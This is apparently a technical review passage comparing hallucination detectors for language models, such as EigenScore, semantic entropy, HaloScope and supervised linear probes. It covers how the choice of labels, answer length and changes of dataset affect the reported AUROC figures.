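These figures fit a sample with 70 wrong answers and 130 right ones. Both methods flagged 67 of the wrong answers, but ROUGE also flagged 100 of the right ones, while the judge flagged 24. One passage of the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to miss hallucinations, but the paper's table shows the opposite.

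The sample was not random, because the researchers deliberately included answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Whenever they disagreed, exactly one of them was wrong. Their accuracies add up to 135%, so their error rates add up to 65%, and they disagreed on at most 130 of the 200 answers. Disagreements were still probably more common than in a random sample, which makes ROUGE look worse than it usually is. But ROUGE and the judge also differed widely on the full dataset. Without examples in the prompt, ROUGE accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions and the judge accepted 39.0%.

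*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* defends ROUGE-L for short answers on the grounds that it works like grading an exam by keywords, and points out that embedding similarity can reject a right answer because of an extra word or two. The keyword comparison fits ROUGE-L recall better than F1, since recall ignores extra words. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) had four people check each of 450 answers and found that judge models agreed with them most closely. ROUGE-L recall came next, when an answer counted as correct only if it contained every word of the reference. ROUGE-L F1 and embedding similarity were very sensitive to the choice of cutoff.

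### EigenScore with a judge's labels

On Natural Questions without examples, switching from ROUGE to the judge lowered EigenScore's AUROC by 0.130 for Llama (from 0.816 to 0.686) and by 0.204 for Mistral (from 0.873 to 0.669). *The Illusion of Progress* reports these drops as 19.0% and 30.4%, which exaggerates them because it divides each drop by the lower score. The table shows the average AUROC over the three datasets.

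| Model and prompt | EigenScore, ROUGE | EigenScore, judge | Semantic entropy, ROUGE | Semantic entropy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.761 | 0.747 | 0.742 | 0.773 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.760 | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.732 |

Which detector looks better also depends on the labels. EigenScore beat semantic entropy in nine of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and prompt with ROUGE labels, but in only one with the judge's labels.

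Five examples in the prompt, with answers such as "Paris" and "100", narrow the gap because they show the model how short an answer should be. With them, the share of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions that ROUGE accepted rose from 7.8% to 20.9%, while the share the judge accepted fell slightly.

Refusals may explain part of EigenScore's improvement for Llama. With examples, Llama refused to answer 692 of the Natural Questions. The experiment counts refusals as hallucinations, and they make up 27% of the hallucinations with examples, compared with 7% without. The results with examples therefore depend partly on how each detector scores a refusal.

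Label errors do not always flatter a detector. Santilli and colleagues prove that errors unrelated to a detector's score only pull its AUROC toward 0.5, while related errors can push it either way. In the unrelated case,

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(true AUROC − 0.5)

where *a* is the share of "wrong" labels that belong to right answers, and *b* is the share of "right" labels that belong to wrong ones. ROUGE marked 92.2% of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions wrong, and the judge 61.0%. If the judge is correct, at least 34% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels are mistakes. Random mistakes on that scale would have turned EigenScore's 0.669 into 0.61 or less. The measured figure was 0.873, so ROUGE's mistakes must fall mainly on answers with high EigenScores.

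### Does EigenScore measure answer length?

Answer length probably links EigenScore to ROUGE, because ROUGE marks long answers wrong and EigenScore tends to be high for them. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy.

The correlation with length makes sense for a score that largely counts distinct wordings, because a longer answer can vary in more places. Suppose each word independently has a 95% chance of matching the model's most common wording. A five-word answer then matches that wording in full 77% of the time, and a twenty-word answer 36% of the time. Ten long answers can all be worded differently even if they agree on the facts.

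With ROUGE labels, a detector that only measured answer length had a higher average AUROC than EigenScore in three of the four combinations of model and prompt. The exception was Llama with five examples, where length scored 0.692 and EigenScore scored 0.761. On Natural Questions with Mistral and no examples, length scored 0.934 and EigenScore scored 0.873. With the judge's labels, those scores fell to 0.634 and 0.669. In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the facts. Four repetitions raised a detector's AUROC with ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964.

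Some of the other results may also be artifacts. Apart from length itself, perplexity had the largest drop of any detector, from an AUROC of 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on Natural Questions. But Mistral's perplexity was lower for longer answers, which ROUGE marks wrong, so flagging high perplexity should have done worse than chance under ROUGE. Yet none of the 216 AUROCs in the full tables is below 0.5. This suggests that the paper reports each score in whichever direction worked better, and choosing that direction requires labels. EigenScore is less likely to be affected because it rises with length.

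Length remains a competitive detector with the judge's labels, which penalize long answers much less. The average length of the ten samples did about as well as EigenScore:

| Model and prompt | EigenScore | Average length | Length of the graded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.686 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.747 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.656 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
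| Mistral, five examples | 0.694 | 0.713 | 0.693 |

Length did worse in tests by Santilli and colleagues on four models and four datasets. When a judge supplied the labels, the length of a single answer ranked last among the detectors. The Llama results above are closer to this than the Mistral results are.

Length can be real evidence of error. A model that doesn't know the answer may hedge or elaborate, and *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that an early mistake can lead to further ones that lengthen the answer. But length may also just reflect the type of question. Suppose half of the questions get short answers, of which 30% are wrong, and half get long ones, of which 60% are wrong. A detector that flags long answers then has an AUROC of 0.65 overall, close to several figures in the table, but does no better than chance (0.5) among answers of the same length.

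EigenScore and length may also be correlated only because both are higher for wrong answers. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested this possibility for a confidence score based on a single answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score's correlation with length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models, and between −0.02 and −0.04 after removing the effect of correctness. On TriviaQA, it stayed at −0.17 and −0.18 for two of the models, so some sensitivity to length remained.

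A shared link to correctness cannot explain EigenScore's much higher correlations with length, 0.83 and 0.89. With AUROCs around 0.7, such a link would produce a correlation below 0.2. Most of the association must therefore exist within the right answers and within the wrong answers, taken separately.

EigenScore may still provide some information about errors that length does not. If it predicted errors only through its correlation with average length, and both had roughly bell-shaped distributions, its AUROC with five examples would be about 0.68 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. The actual figures were 0.747 and 0.694, which suggests some extra information for Llama and almost none for Mistral. These estimates are rough, partly because the correlations may come from runs with a different prompt.

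A more conclusive test would compute the AUROC separately within narrow bands of answer length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector that does not measure spread. The AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four quarters of the length range, although the share of hallucinations rose from 45% in the shortest quarter to 70% in the longest. It was 0.865 for the longest tenth, but that group had only 31 answers. None of these studies tests EigenScore this way. *D-Score* (2026), which proposes another score based on the spectrum of hidden states, lists results by length among the tests still needed.

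### EigenScore's results across papers

The next table compares EigenScore's AUROC on three datasets in Chen and colleagues' work with its AUROC in the two later papers. All the tests used ten samples.

| Source, model and prompt | Temperature | Labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | 0.5 | ROUGE, 0.5 | 0.771 | 0.829 | 0.812 |
| *Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.0 | ROUGE, 0.5 | 0.706 | 0.780 | 0.720 |
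| *Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, Mistral-7B | 1.0 | ROUGE, 0.5 | 0.763 | 0.758 | 0.712 |
| *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | 1.0 | ROUGE, 0.3 | 0.816 | 0.752 | 0.720 |
| The same | 1.0 | Judge | 0.686 | 0.734 | 0.638 |
| The same, five examples | 1.0 | Judge | 0.744 | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral-7B, no examples | 1.0 | ROUGE, 0.3 | 0.873 | 0.775 | 0.803 |
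| The same | 1.0 | Judge | 0.669 | 0.652 | 0.648 |
| The same, five examples | 1.0 | Judge | 0.686 | 0.706 | 0.691 |

Every result with a judge's labels is below the original figure for its dataset. The labels are not the only reason, since the TriviaQA result was already about 0.05 to 0.07 lower in the second paper, which used the same type of label and nearly the same cutoff. Temperature probably matters little, because EigenScore did about equally well at 0.5 and 1.0 on Mistral-7B. But the models differ, and the prompts and answer lengths may too. On SQuAD, Chen and colleagues gave the model the passage, while *The Illusion of Progress* did not. Du and colleagues' figure of 0.740 on TriviaQA, with labels from a learned similarity measure, is also well below the original.

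The effective-rank paper might also implement EigenScore differently. It reports scores as low as −65, but an average of natural logarithms with α at 0.001 cannot go below −6.9. For two of its Llama-2-7b questions, dividing the squared singular values by the number of coordinates and then summing the ten logarithms, instead of averaging them, reproduces the reported scores. Summing ranks the questions in the same order as averaging, so this difference alone would be harmless.

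*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) used INSIDE, the method that includes EigenScore, as a baseline for its own detector. The detector picks out key facts such as names and numbers from an answer, writes a question about each, and asks the model again. A judge compares the new answers with the original. A fact that passes this check still counts as hallucinated if the model's five most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. GPT-4.1 mini labeled the answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in that order.

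| Detector | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIDE | 0.61, 0.54 | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.68 |
| Key-fact check | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.71 |

These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, so they can't be compared with the AUROCs in the previous table. On this measure, a random ranking's expected score equals the share of answers that are hallucinations. Gupta and colleagues do not give that share for Llama and Qwen. For three Phi-3 models, it was 54% to 65% on Natural Questions, 60% to 69% on HotpotQA and 46% to 50% on WebQuestions. If the shares for Llama and Qwen are similar, INSIDE was no better than random on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

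*The Illusion of Progress* reports a slightly better result for EigenScore on the same measure. When Llama answered Natural Questions with no examples, EigenScore scored 0.670 by the judge's labels, compared with 0.57 for a random ranking. INSIDE was also faster than the key-fact check in Gupta and colleagues' test, taking about 5 seconds per question instead of 9.5.

One newer test is poorly suited to EigenScore. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports AUROCs between 0.433 and 0.529 for EigenScore on 12 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets supply a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, as in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test on TruthfulQA, but EigenScore uses only answers that the model samples from the prompt. The two supplied answers therefore get the same score, apart from random variation, and the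 AUROC should be near 0.5 however well EigenScore detects the model's own errors. Aiersilan attributes the low AUROCs to this mismatch rather than to EigenScore itself.

The OpenHalDet benchmark avoids this problem by grading answers that the model generates. Li and colleagues label every dataset with GPT-4o mini and leave out refusals, which removes the uncertainty about how to count them. Besides question answering, they test detectors on summaries, code, tool use and text in several languages. They found that a detector's performance depends on both the task and the model, so even a result from a fair test on trivia questions may not carry over to other uses.

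### What happens when the subject changes

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested how a change of subject affects detectors that use the geometry of hidden states. They used scores computed from a single response, so their results do not apply directly to EigenScore. One of them, the hidden score, has a similar formula:

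hidden score = (1/*m*) log det(*HH*ᵀ)

Here *H* has one row for each of the *m* tokens in the response, whereas EigenScore uses one vector for each sampled answer. Matrix entropy also uses *H*, but takes the entropy of its normalized eigenvalues. The attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself, meaning how much the model uses a token's own representation when updating it.

The researchers wrote responses with numerical answers in three subjects: multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. A typical response was "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They made wrong versions by adding or subtracting a whole number, then ran all the responses through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the AUROC for the largest errors, with the best layer chosen in each case.

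| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Combining the subjects hurts because the scores differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Suppose the subjects are equally common, have equal error rates, and have scores that do not overlap at all. A third of the pairs of right and wrong answers then come from the same subject. In the other two thirds, the subject alone decides the order, which is correct half the time. The combined AUROC is therefore

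(1/3) × average AUROC within subjects + (2/3) × 0.5

For the hidden score, the average within subjects is 0.71, from which the formula gives 0.57, matching the measured value. The formula also gives 0.56 for matrix entropy and 0.58 for the attention score, close to the measured 0.56 and 0.60. In this experiment, the scores were almost useless for comparing answers from different subjects.

EigenScore could have a similar problem if some subjects invite longer or more varied answers than others.

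The results also depended on the type of error. When a response repeated itself with contradictory numbers, the hidden score ranked it as safer than a correct response almost every time, with an AUROC of 0.03 across the three subjects. Matrix entropy detected these responses almost perfectly. For responses that ended too early, the hidden score did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.39 for matrix entropy.

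Yeats and colleagues correct for the subject by comparing each response with altered copies of itself. They change the answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, and compute the score *f* for each copy. If μ is the average of the six scores and *s* is their standard deviation, the corrected score is

*f** = (*f* − μ) / *s*

The copies share the question and the wording, so subtracting their average removes most of the difference between subjects. With all three subjects pooled, this raised the hidden score's AUROC on the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96 and the attention score's from 0.55 to 0.89.

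The test suits the correction unusually well, because the researchers made the wrong answers the same way they made the altered copies. Names and explanations don't have obvious nearby values to swap in, as numbers do. To use the method on ordinary text, a program would first have to find the words that give the answer and then choose plausible replacements for them.

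## How do these detectors compare with supervised probes?

Scores built on spread or geometry can differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. A supervised probe can avoid this problem because labels show which differences between hidden states go with errors. In the earlier example with history and chemistry questions, HaloScope's leading direction separated the subjects. A probe trained with labels on the same pool would give that direction a weight of about zero, because a fifth of the answers in each subject are false. It would rely instead on the smaller difference between true and false answers.

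### Training a probe

Many later studies use Azaria and Mitchell's probe, known as SAPLMA, as their baseline. To train such a probe, a program feeds each labeled statement, or each question with its answer, through the language model once and saves the last token's hidden state *h* from one layer. A small classifier then learns to predict the label. The simplest choice is logistic regression, which computes

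*p*(false) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimize

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + *c*‖*w*‖²

where *y* is 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one, and *c* sets the penalty on large weights. The program usually repeats this for several layers and keeps the one that does best on labeled answers set aside for the purpose. To check a new answer, it takes a hidden state the model has already computed, multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results. It draws no extra samples.

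Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network instead of logistic regression, but the difference seems to matter little. Aiersilan trained both kinds of probe on 280 prepared answers per dataset, and the network never beat logistic regression by more than 0.010 AUROC. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, logistic regression had AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.915 on TruthfulQA and 0.921 to 0.960 on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the layer that scored best on the test set, which had only 80 answers per dataset.

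Two other datasets gave nearly perfect scores, but for reasons that may have little to do with truth. One has 400 statements built from only 78 facts, so the training and test sets must share many facts. The other is HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones written by a language model. Attention in the first layer, before the model has done much processing, already separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941, which suggests a surface difference such as length.

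A probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few hundred labels perfectly without learning anything useful. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports this kind of overfitting even with 15,090 labeled answers. At default settings, its probe on Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of up to 0.9995 on the training answers but only 0.801 on new ones. Compressing the hidden states to their 512 directions of greatest variance before training raised the AUROC on new answers to 0.894. Tuning the penalty on the weights, without compression, worked slightly better.

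### The labels that label-free detectors use

Du and colleagues used 100 labeled questions to choose HaloScope's layer, number of directions and cut-off. They also compared results for embeddings taken from different points inside the layer, and chose a different point for OPT-6.7B than for LLaMA-2. On TruthfulQA, this raised the AUROC for OPT-6.7B from 0.690 to 0.732. The figures in that comparison match those in the main results, so the choice seems to have relied on the test labels.

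Detectors that measure spread have fewer settings than supervised probes, but the thresholds for EigenScore and *Semantic Volume* were chosen using labeled answers, as was the noise level in the method that perturbs the model.

A detector needs a threshold to decide which answers to flag. A team can set one without labels by fixing the share of answers to flag. If it has time to check 5% of answers, it can flag the 5% with the highest scores. But it won't know in advance how many of the flags will be right, or how many errors it will miss.

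The share of flags that are correct also depends on the error rate. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. Then 74% of its flags are correct when 35% of answers are wrong, but only 37% are correct when 10% of answers are wrong. Rathmayr and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. With the flagging threshold set at a predicted probability of 0.5, their best probe had an F1 score of 0.763 on a test set where 35% of answers contained hallucinations. F1 fell to about 0.40 on answers from two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time.

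A fair evaluation would therefore compare HaloScope with a probe trained on the same 100 labels rather than on thousands, but Du and colleagues did not test such a probe.

### How many labels does a probe need?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained probes on amounts of data ranging from 25 labeled answers to the full training set. Their own probe, DRIFT, uses the differences between hidden states at four layers. On TruthfulQA, both DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best results with 250 labels. On HaluBench, 20 labels were about as good as 400.

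Other classifiers can also work with few labeled examples. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports satisfactory results with 128 labeled answers. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.936 with 50 labeled examples of each kind, 0.033 lower than with full training data. However, that detector checks individual tokens from a model that answers questions about pictures, which may be an easier task.

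A simplified calculation shows why the number of coordinates matters. Suppose each hidden state has *d* coordinates with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the averages of true and false answers lie a distance *D* apart. A basic probe subtracts the average of *n* labeled true answers from the average of *n* labeled false ones and scores new answers along the resulting direction. Both averages contain noise in every coordinate, so the direction is off by a random vector with an average squared length of 2*d*/*n*. The AUROC is then approximately

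Φ(*D*² / √(2(*D*² + 2*d*/*n*)))

where Φ is the same normal probability as in the HaloScope formula. With *D* = 2, unlimited labels would give 0.92. Smaller numbers of labels, half of them for false answers, give these results:

| Labeled answers | 4,096 coordinates | 100 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The last column assumes that compressing the hidden states to 100 directions loses none of the signal that separates true answers from false ones. Finding the directions of greatest variance takes no labels, and in Lee and colleagues' test on TruthfulQA, the top 100 kept nearly all of the signal. One could therefore find the directions from an unlabeled pool and fit the probe on a small labeled set. HaloScope also derives its training labels from the unlabeled pool, which is riskier. Real hidden states vary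 much more in some directions than in others, so a penalized probe on all 4,096 coordinates may need fewer labels than the middle column suggests.

Park and colleagues came closest to using a pool this way. They supplemented a few dozen labeled answers with pseudo-labeled ones, which brought a modest gain.

### HaloScope's ceiling test

To see how much HaloScope loses by guessing its labels, Du and colleagues labeled every answer in the TruthfulQA pool as true or hallucinated and trained a classifier on those labels. With LLaMA-2-7b-chat, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.810, which they call an upper bound, and HaloScope had 0.786.

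The gap of 0.024 is too small to measure reliably with about 204 test questions. If half the answers are wrong, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03. Testing both classifiers on the same questions reduces the error in the difference, but HaloScope's result varied by more than 0.024 when Du and colleagues changed the size of the pool.

The score of 0.810 may also be well below what a better-designed probe could reach with the same 512 labels. If the labeled classifier has the same design as HaloScope's, it has about 4.2 million weights, or roughly 8,000 per label. Rathmayr and colleagues gained up to 0.10 by restricting a probe that had far fewer weights. The ceiling test shows only that pseudo-labels worked nearly as well as real labels for one classifier on one dataset.

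### A comparison on Llama-3.3-70B

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows the AUROC of eight of them and of a control that uses only the text of the answers.

| Detector | Correctness labels in training | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | Yes | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Variance across ten samples | Yes | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
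| HaloScope | No | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| MIND | No | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| INSIDE | No | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | No | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Asking the model | No | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Text similarity (control) | n/a | 0.69 | 0.77 | n/a |

On HaluBench, the supervised probes scored far higher than every label-free detector. Results were similar for other models, and the SAPLMA probe averaged 0.879 across twelve of them.

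The control tests for leaked answers. Four of the study's six datasets put an answer in the prompt, so a detector might respond to the answer's wording rather than its truth. The control represents each answer by its word counts, with more weight on rare words, and computes the cosine between the hallucinated and reference answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu discount any detector that scores within 0.05 of this control. On HaluEval, the control scored 0.98 and DRIFT scored 0.96. DRIFT scored only 0.62 when they reran it on answers the model had written freely.

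That second run is better evidence of leakage than the control is. The control's published formula gives each question a single number, so it cannot rank the question's right answer above its wrong one. If the code instead compares each answer with the reference, the right answer is identical to the reference, and a high AUROC is almost guaranteed. A detector could use that comparison only if the prompt contained the reference.

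The control's score of 0.77 on HaluBench is also a problem, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu elsewhere report that the control scores about 0.50 on datasets without leaked answers. SAPLMA scores 0.14 higher than the control on HaluBench, so wording alone probably does not explain SAPLMA's result, but it could explain part of the result.

### Did the study test the published methods?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaloScope's score as the reconstruction error left after keeping only the top directions of a singular value decomposition. The published score measures the opposite part of the embedding. For a centered embedding *f* and the top *k* directions *v*ⱼ,

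‖*f*‖² = Σⱼ (*f* · *v*ⱼ)² + reconstruction error

HaloScope uses a weighted version of the sum. Without the weights, a larger sum would mean a smaller error among embeddings of equal length, so the two scores would rank those answers in opposite orders. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also mention a later run with corrected official code, so it is unclear which version scored 0.67. Half of the HaluBench answers are wrong, which also puts a squared projection at a disadvantage.

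Their version of MIND also differs from Su and colleagues' original in that it derives its pseudo-labels from entropy rather than by comparing the model's text with Wikipedia.

The result for INSIDE depends on where the graded answers came from. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that the tested model wrote its own answers on RAGTruth and HaluBench. But Rathmayr and colleagues explain that the human labels in RAGTruth belong to answers from six models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2). None of these is among the twelve tested models. For HaluBench, Hussain and Kantarcioglu list one set of 250 right and 250 wrong answers. Twelve models writing their own answers are unlikely to all be wrong exactly half the time, so these labels probably belong to supplied answers as well.

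INSIDE never processes a supplied answer, so its result should be near 0.50, as it was in Aiersilan's test. SAPLMA, HaloScope and MIND do process the supplied answer, so their results on HaluBench are some evidence about the value of labels. But SAPLMA's lead over INSIDE is little evidence of how well either would detect a model's own errors.

The study may also underrate probes. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.656 for SAPLMA, while Aiersilan's linear probe on the same model scored 0.914. The choice of layer may explain part of the gap. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used layers between 60% and 85% of the way through the network, and Aiersilan's probe did best at layer 13 of 32.

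### Can a probe work on RAGTruth?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu say every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although their own table includes a 0.78, and they call the dataset unsolved for detectors that use internal states. Rathmayr and colleagues later reached 0.879 to 0.894 with linear probes. They also cite an earlier result of 0.803 for SAPLMA itself on RAGTruth answers written by Llama models.

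Rathmayr and colleagues use the hidden states of a separate open model, the observer, rather than those of the model that wrote the answer. The observer processes the source passage, the question and the finished answer in one pass. They average its hidden states at a middle layer over the answer's tokens and apply a linear probe. Asking the same observer models directly whether the answer contained unsupported claims gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, although a better prompt might have raised them.

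The best probe from Rathmayr and colleagues does not depend mainly on answer length, which is a concern with EigenScore. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. When they sorted answers into ten bands by length and compared only answers within the same band, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

More training data may explain some of the disagreement with *PARALLAX*. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 labeled answers, while 80% of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 500 is 400. But a smaller training set would not obviously reduce a probe to chance. Another possible cause is that the labels don't match the texts. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu generated new answers with Llama-3.3-70B but kept the labels of the original ones, the labels would have little to do with the new answers, and every detector would score close to 0.5.

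The kind of label mattered more than the number of labels. Rathmayr and colleagues also tried probes trained on up to 428,619 answers to ordinary questions, labeled by word overlap and without source passages. These probes scored 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth. They also differed from the human-labeled probes in other settings, but even after allowing for the largest of these differences, the human-labeled probes scored 0.080 to 0.208 higher.

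Using an observer model also lets probes work on closed models. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one model's answers out of the training data, the probe's AUROC on those answers changed by about 0.02 at most. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tested detectors that add a few trainable vectors to the prompt of a linear probe, and found that these could also assess other models' answers. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers. But for a given set of answers, the best detector was usually the one built on the largest model, even when another model had written them.

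### Adding labels to a measure of spread

A detector can also combine labels with spread, as the variance classifier in *PARALLAX* does. Its scores of 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.82 on HaluBench look promising, but they are hard to explain if the study really sampled at temperature 0.

If the 0.82 is nevertheless right, the classifier must be predicting the label from the question and its passage, without the supplied answer, because the completions depend only on the prompt. The other probes may be partly doing the same. For example, part of SAPLMA's 0.91 could come from recognizing kinds of question that tend to come with wrong answers.

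Srey and colleagues measure spread across the layers of a single answer, which avoids extra sampling. For each token, they take the hidden states *h*ₗ from all layers and compute

*v* = log det(Σ + α*I*)

*c* = 1 − ‖average over layers of *h*ₗ/‖*h*ₗ‖ ‖

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the token's hidden states across layers. The log determinant *v* has the same form as EigenScore, with layers in place of samples. The circular variance *c* is zero if the token's hidden states point in the same direction in every layer and approaches 1 if they cancel out. The third feature is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. A small network processes the three numbers token by token and learns from labels which patterns are associated with wrong answers.

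With Ministral-8B, a classifier on these three numbers had an average AUROC of 0.763 over nine test sets, compared with 0.755 for one on the full hidden states. Combining the three numbers with hidden states compressed to a few directions gave 0.781. Without entropy, the two measures of spread across layers scored 0.713, still well above the AUROC of about 0.57 in the label-free test of effective rank within a single response. Labels let the classifier learn which patterns of spread matter instead of assuming that more spread means more doubt, though the tests also differ in other ways.

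### Do probes work on new kinds of question?

Probes often fail on questions unlike their training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a separate DRIFT probe on each of their six datasets and tested it on the other five. The average AUROC over the 30 combinations was 0.50, which is chance level. Four of the six probes scored below 0.6 even on their own dataset, so they had learned little that could transfer. The best one, trained on HaluBench, scored 0.80 there and between 0.48 and 0.60 elsewhere. The probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, which means it usually rated correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated than actual hallucinations.

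Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe on two of three datasets and tested it on the third, using Gemma 3 12B. The probe's AUROC was 0.549 on trivia, 0.512 on medical questions and 0.568 on arithmetic, even though each dataset provided at least 6,000 labeled training answers.

Srey and colleagues' results can be compared directly with label-free scores because both come from Ministral-8B answering the same seven question sets. The table gives the average AUROC.

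| Detector | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.71 | 0.49 | |
| Classifier on spread across layers and entropy | 0.73 | 0.61 | |
| Semantic entropy | | | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | | | 0.64 |

The classifiers did better than the label-free scores when trained on labels from the same dataset, but worse when the labels came from another dataset. The hidden-state figures match the version that compressed the states to ten directions, so a probe on the full states might transfer differently. The label-free scores also varied in quality across datasets, with semantic entropy scoring 0.80 on TriviaQA but only 0.48 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

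Supervised probes sometimes transfer between datasets. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, trained classifiers on hidden states, token probabilities and entropies. Moving the classifiers from TriviaQA to CoQA, or the reverse, lowered the AUROC by only 0.028 on average across three models. With Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B, however, the transferred classifier's AUROC was at most 0.010 higher than that of the best label-free score. Its lead was large only with LLaMA2-7B, at 0.108 on TriviaQA and 0.161 on CoQA.

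These losses may be small because the two tasks are similar. Both datasets mostly have short free-text answers, and Liu, Pan and colleagues labeled both by the same word-overlap rule, so a classifier could reuse anything it had learned about that rule. Token probabilities alone also transferred well, with an average loss of 0.017.

Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes only on RAGTruth and found that they transferred unevenly to HaluEval. The probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions but 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries, even though RAGTruth also includes summaries. The scores on questions may be too favorable, because HaluEval's correct and hallucinated answers are easy to tell apart by their text alone.

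A semantic entropy probe might transfer better than an ordinary one because its training target does not depend on how a particular dataset grades answers. In its summary of earlier work, *KA2L* (2026) reports that these probes generalize better.

Label-free scores have no trained weights, so they avoid the failures that come from fitting weights to one set of questions. Their settings can still be unsuitable for new questions, as EigenScore's threshold is for yes-or-no questions. HaloScope has trained weights, so it can fail in the same way as a probe.

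### Choosing a detector

The choice between these detectors and supervised probes depends on what the operator can access, how many labels they have from the intended use, and whether they can afford extra samples.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only text available, no labels, extra samples affordable | Semantic entropy or the spread of sentence embeddings | Misses errors the model repeats |
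| Token probabilities available, no labels, no extra samples | Perplexity | Misses errors to which the model gives a high probability |
| Hidden states available, no labels, extra samples affordable | EigenScore or effective rank, tested against perplexity and text-based measures | May add little to the cheaper scores |
| A few dozen labels and a large unlabeled pool | A probe on directions found in the pool, or the method of Park and colleagues | Too few labels left to check the result |
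| A few hundred labels from the intended use | A penalized linear probe on a middle layer | Can fail when the questions change |
| Thousands of labels for answers based on documents, closed model | A probe on an open observer model | Needs labels of the same kind and a threshold suited to the error rate |
| Labels only from other kinds of question | A label-free score | Accuracy on the new questions is unknown |

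About 100 labeled answers from the intended use are always worth having, even if only for testing. If half the answers are incorrect, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05. This is precise enough to show when a probe does no better than chance on new questions, but not to choose between two detectors whose AUROCs differ by 0.02.

Labels are worth collecting if the main concern is misconceptions that the model repeats every time, even when the operator can sample many answers. In Tan and colleagues' tests, supervised probes detected such errors far better than semantic entropy did, even on a new dataset. If labels are unavailable, checking the answer against a source or a different model is more useful than drawing more samples from the same model.
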